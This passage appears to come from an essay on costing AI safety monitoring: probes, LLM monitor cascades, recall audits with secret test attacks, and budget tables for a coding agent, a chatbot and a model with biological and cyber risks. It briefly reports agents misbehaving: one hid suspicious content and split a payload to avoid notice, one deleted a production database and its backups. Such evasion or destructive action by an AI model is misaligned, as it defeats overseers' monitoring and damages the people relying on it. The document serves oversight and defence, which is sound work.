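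Some of these objections would be weaker if the regulator required deployers below 5% to use the remaining compute for random audits of unflagged traffic. For example, the two-stage cascade has a 1.4% overhead, and its second monitor would add 25% if it read everything. Auditing about 15% of unflagged sessions with that monitor would bring the total to roughly 5%. The deployer would learn far more about what its probe misses, and a more efficient cascade would leave more compute for audits. The rule would still be blunt for low-risk services, but it would no longer reward waste, provided auditors checked that the sampling was random.

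A recall target is the main alternative. An outside auditor could feed several hundred simulated attacks into a deployer's traffic and require the monitors to catch 90% of them in time, without flagging more than a set share of harmless sessions. The limit on false flags is essential because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. Unlike a cap on harmful sessions, this test gives the deployer no reason to avoid detecting attacks, because the auditor knows how many there were. As with planted cases for reviewers, the auditor would need to keep the attacks secret and write new ones regularly, and the test would provide little evidence about attacks nobody has imagined. It would still distinguish a deployer whose monitoring works with a 1% compute overhead from one whose monitoring fails despite a 20% overhead.

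## Monitoring budgets for three deployments

No current rule tells a deployer how much monitoring to buy, so it has to work out a budget of its own. One way to do it takes five steps:

1. Estimate how many sessions the model handles in a month, how many of them are harmful, and how much a harmful one costs if nobody stops it.
2. List the available monitors, with the cost and recall of each.
3. Add the cost of reviewing flags and of wrongly stopping harmless work.
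4. Start with the cheapest option and move to a more expensive one only if the extra money prevents a larger loss.
5. Repeat the calculation with each guess ten times lower and ten times higher.

The deployer should also label every input as measured or assumed, because otherwise someone reading the spreadsheet can't tell which figures are guesses.

### A company coding agent

Suppose a company's engineers use a coding agent for a million sessions a month. The company could monitor these sessions with a probe, a cascade, or an LLM that reads every session.

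| Monthly input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | Assumed (a real company can count them) |
| Inference bill | $2,000,000 | Assumed (a real company has the invoice) |
| Average length of a session's record | 100,000 tokens | Assumed (a real company can count them) |
| Price of an LLM monitor | $4 per million tokens read | Measured (list price) |
| Cost of the probe | $2,000 | Assumed |
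| Sessions the cascade escalates | 9.5% | Assumed |
| Recall of probe, cascade and LLM monitor | 60%, 85% and 92% | Assumed |
| Harmful sessions | 10 | Assumed |
| Loss from each harmful session | $50,000 | Assumed |

Anthropic puts the average cost of its coding agent at $150 to $250 per developer per month, so the assumed monthly bill of $2,000,000 would suit a company with roughly 8,000 to 13,000 developers. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at the assumed $4. At that price, reading one session costs 40 cents and reading all of them costs $400,000. The cascade costs $2,000 for the probe and $38,000 for the LLM monitor to read the 9.5% of sessions that are escalated.

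The estimate of 10 harmful sessions per million is little more than a guess. OpenAI's rate of fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 coding-agent records would also fit one or 50 harmful sessions per million.

The $50,000 figure matches at least one real case. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an accounting agent at a financial firm that met a corrupted value and kept trying to fix it. The agent made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and ran up about $50,000 in charges, with no attacker involved. The bill excludes the cost of disrupted business transactions.

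Without monitoring, the company loses $500,000 a month.

| Option | Cost | Harmful sessions caught | Loss prevented | Net saving | Cost per additional catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | $2,000 | 6 | $300,000 | $298,000 | $333 |
| Cascade | $40,000 | 8.5 | $425,000 | $385,000 | $15,200 |
| LLM monitor on everything | $400,000 | 9.2 | $460,000 | $60,000 | about $514,000 |

The company should buy the cascade. It catches more than the probe does alone because its probe runs at a lower threshold and the LLM monitor checks the extra flags. Reading everything would cost $360,000 more than the cascade and prevent only $35,000 more in losses, so the extra spending would be worthwhile only if an incident cost more than about $514,000. Reading everything still beats no monitoring by $60,000, so a team that never priced the cascade could easily justify it.

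Some incidents do cost that much. IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, based on 602 organisations that had one. Its average for "AI-enabled" breaches is $6 million, but these are mostly attacks by outsiders using deepfakes and AI-made malware, not accidents with a company's own agents. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day in October on investigating intrusions by its agents, with 50 petabytes of data to search. One day of that spending is close to the break-even point. An ordinary company would have far less data to search, but it could face a similar kind of bill if its agents got into other firms' systems.

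### Adding reviewers' time

The figures so far leave out the cost of reviewing flagged sessions. Suppose that each review takes an engineer 20 minutes and costs $30, and that the three options wrongly flag 1%, 0.1% and 0.2% of harmless sessions.

| Option | Flags to review | Cost of reviews | Net saving after reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | about 10,000 | $300,000 | −$2,000 |
| Cascade | about 1,000 | $30,000 | $355,000 |
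| LLM monitor on everything | about 2,000 | $60,000 | $0 |

The cascade is still the best choice, but the probe, previously a close second, is now slightly worse than no monitoring. Reviewing the probe's flags would take 3,333 hours, the work of about 28 full-time engineers, compared with three for the cascade. If each review cost $6.67, the figure used earlier for ten-minute reviews, the probe would save about $231,000 a month. But ten minutes seems short for reviewing a 100,000-token record, even if the monitor points to the suspicious passage.

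Reviews also raise the point at which reading everything becomes worthwhile, from $514,000 per incident to about $557,000.

### Changing the guesses

The number of harmful sessions and the loss from each affect the result only through their product, the expected loss, so the company can vary just that product. The same is true of the number of flags and the price of a review.

| Change | Probe | Cascade | LLM monitor on everything |
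|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$2,000 | $355,000 | $0 |
| Expected loss of $50,000 | −$272,000 | −$27,500 | −$414,000 |
| Expected loss of $5,000,000 | $2,698,000 | $4,180,000 | $4,140,000 |
| Reviews at $3 | $268,000 | $382,000 | $54,000 |
| Reviews at $300 | −$2,702,000 | $85,000 | −$540,000 |
| LLM monitor at $0.40 per million tokens | −$2,000 | $389,200 | $360,000 |
| LLM monitor at $40 per million tokens | −$2,000 | $13,000 | −$3,600,000 |

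The cascade does better than the other two in every row, which is reassuring because many of the inputs are guesses. It loses money only when the expected loss is a tenth of the original guess. Even then, the company might do better with a very strict threshold than with no monitoring. If the probe's top 100 flags included three of ten harmful sessions, each causing a $5,000 loss, the company would spend $5,000 on the probe and reviews to prevent $15,000 of loss.

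Token prices vary so much that, at OpenAI's list prices, reading all the sessions would cost $20,000 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $1,000,000 with GPT-6 Astra. *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that Luna's input price fell from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens on July 30. If Luna matched the 92% recall and 0.2% false positive rate assumed for Sol, reading everything with it would have saved $300,000 before the price cut and $380,000 after, compared with $355,000 for the original cascade. A cascade with Luna as its second stage would save slightly more, about $391,000.

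Those last two options differ by only $11,000, and each percentage point of recall is worth $5,000, so the company would have to test Luna on its own records before choosing. Luna's results in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark aren't enough to decide, because the benchmark allowed up to 10% of harmless records to be flagged, which here would mean 100,000 reviews costing $3 million.

A company that rents its coding model and can't attach a probe could also use Luna as the first stage and Sol as the second. This would cost $58,000 and still save the company $337,000, with the same recall and flags.

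All these figures assume that catching a harmful session prevents the whole loss. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the cloud provider's system let a single call delete both the database and its backups. A monitor that read the record afterwards would have prevented none of the damage. If half the loss in caught sessions had already occurred before anyone acted, the cascade would save $142,500 and reading everything would lose $230,000. The cascade breaks even when it prevents about 16% of the loss in the sessions it catches.

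A rule requiring human approval for every deletion of a production database would have cost PocketOS almost nothing. A company should estimate the cost of such controls before it buys more monitoring, because they lower the expected loss and therefore the amount worth spending on monitoring.

### The coding agent's first month

This company's best monitoring budget depends most on its loss per incident. Published figures for that loss run from $50,000 to $6 million, a wider range than for any other input.

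The deployer could narrow the range without waiting for a disaster by spending the first month listing every system its agents can change and asking the owners what an hour of downtime costs. A 30-hour outage at $2,000 an hour costs $60,000, so the cascade is enough. At $20,000 an hour, the same outage costs $600,000, which would justify reading everything.

Most companies will find that a few systems account for nearly all the danger. Suppose 5% of sessions can write to production databases, and four of the ten harmful sessions are among them. Reading only that 5% in full would cost $19,500 more than running the cascade on them, including reviews, and would catch 0.28 more harmful sessions a month. That is worthwhile if an incident there costs more than about $70,000, a much lower threshold than $557,000. I expect many companies to use a mixture like this, since permissions are easy to look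 up and are a good guide to the stakes.

The first month would also improve the estimate of how common harm is. If the cascade caught eight harmful sessions and its recall really was 85%, the true rate would probably be between 4 and 19 harmful sessions a month. Reviewers would learn why those sessions went wrong, too. In a case described by IT Brief UK, OpenAI's coding agent hid suspicious content and split a payload into small steps. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this. Rewording them made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

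The company can check recall by replaying known harmful sessions, as OpenAI did with a small set of internal cases in which a model had misbehaved. OpenAI's new monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low severity. A small set is enough to reveal a broken monitor, but too small to reliably distinguish monitors with similar recall. If a monitor caught 85 of 100 replayed sessions, its recall on such sessions could be from about 77% to 91%. Reliably distinguishing a monitor with 85% recall from one with 92% would take about 300 sessions for each.

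### A customer-service chatbot

Suppose a retailer runs a chatbot that answers questions but has no tools, so it can't issue refunds or change an order. It handles a million conversations a month, averaging 3,000 tokens each. In 1,000 of them it says something harmful, such as promising a discount that doesn't exist, which costs $20 on average. A monitor catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The retailer blocks every flagged reply, and each wrong block costs $5 on average because some customers phone a call centre or give up on a purchase. All these figures are assumed.

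Reading every conversation and writing a 20-token verdict costs only about $620 a month at Luna's list price, which is a measured input. OpenAI also lists a free moderation model. But the monitor prevents $16,000 of harm while its wrong blocks cost about $50,000, so the retailer is about $35,000 worse off. Only 7% of the monitor's flags are correct, and under the threshold formula it should block only when the chance of harm is above 20%.

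The table shows the monthly result for other guesses.

| Average loss from a miss | Wrong block costs $0.50 | Wrong block costs $5 | Wrong block costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | −$4,000 | −$49,000 | −$499,000 |
| $20 | $10,000 | −$35,000 | −$484,000 |
| $200 | $154,000 | $109,000 | −$340,000 |

The cost of a wrong block matters most here, and the retailer can partly control it. If the chatbot responded to a flag by showing the official refund policy instead of refusing to answer, a false alarm might cost 50 cents instead of $5, and the same monitor would save about $10,000 a month. A few topics need separate treatment. For example, a bad reply to a suicidal customer could do far more than $20 of harm, so the retailer should use a much lower threshold for flagging these conversations and pass the flagged ones to a person.

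In the first month, the retailer could run the monitor without acting on its flags and have staff label 500 of them, which would take about 17 hours at two minutes each. If 37 were correct, the true share of correct flags would probably be between 5% and 10%, too low for blocking. The retailer could then block a random half of the flagged replies for a week or two and compare how many customers in each half phoned the call centre or left without buying.

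Customers' replies can help find errors that monitoring missed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) reports that reasoning models can find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from how users respond. For example, a customer who writes "that's not what your website says" has already flagged the error. The method will miss wrong answers that customers believe, and those customers may be the ones who lose money.

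### A public model with dangerous abilities

For a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the deployer can set a recall target instead of estimating the loss, then choose the cheapest monitoring system that meets the target.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a public model of this kind, with safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. The model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a request with 3,000 input tokens and 650 output tokens costs 5 cents. A deployer with 100 million such requests a month would pay $5 million a month. In this example, the deployer wants to catch at least 95% of test attacks while flagging no more than 0.1% of harmless requests. The prices are real, but everything in the table is assumed. The 1% and 25% overheads are close to Anthropic's published results for older systems.

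| Option | Overhead | Monthly cost | Attacks caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.1% | $5,000 | 80% | 0.5% |
| Cascade | 1% | $50,000 | 95% | 0.05% |
| Cascade that escalates more | 5% | $250,000 | 97% | 0.08% |
| LLM monitor on everything | 25% | $1,250,000 | 98% | 0.2% |

The 1% cascade uses the least compute of the options that meet the target, and this would hold even if the estimated number of attackers were off by a factor of ten. A 97% recall target would require the 5% cascade. If the deployer allowed only a tenth as many misses (99.5% recall), no option in the table would be enough, and it would have to remove the dangerous ability or restrict who can use it. Anthropic already restricts certain cyber and biology abilities to customers it has verified.

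The deployer can still check whether a target is reasonable. The 1% cascade flags 50,000 harmless requests a month. If each flag led to a refusal costing $10, the total would be $500,000, ten times the cost of the compute. Anthropic reroutes many flagged requests to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. If that reduces the cost to $1 per flag, raising the target from 95% to 97% adds $200,000 a month in compute and $30,000 in false flags. The increase is worthwhile if the expected loss without monitoring is above $11.5 million a month, or about two breaches at IBM's $6 million average. A deployer can debate whether its model would enable two such breaches a month. It has no comparable average for biological weapons, so the target there remains a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

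Recall against determined attackers matters most in this case, and a per-message catch rate can easily overstate it. If a monitor catches 95% of attempts but the deployer takes no action against the accounts involved, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The deployer should therefore count how many attackers succeed, as well as how many messages the monitor catches, and suspend accounts that keep triggering flags.

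In the first month, the deployer could run 300 secret test attacks for each kind of danger. It could be 95% confident that recall on such attacks is above 95% only if the monitor missed no more than eight of the 300. The deployer should also pay skilled testers to look for new attack methods and record how many hours each success takes. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. A deployer with a similar policy could search the past month's traffic whenever its testers found a new method, to check whether anyone had already used it.
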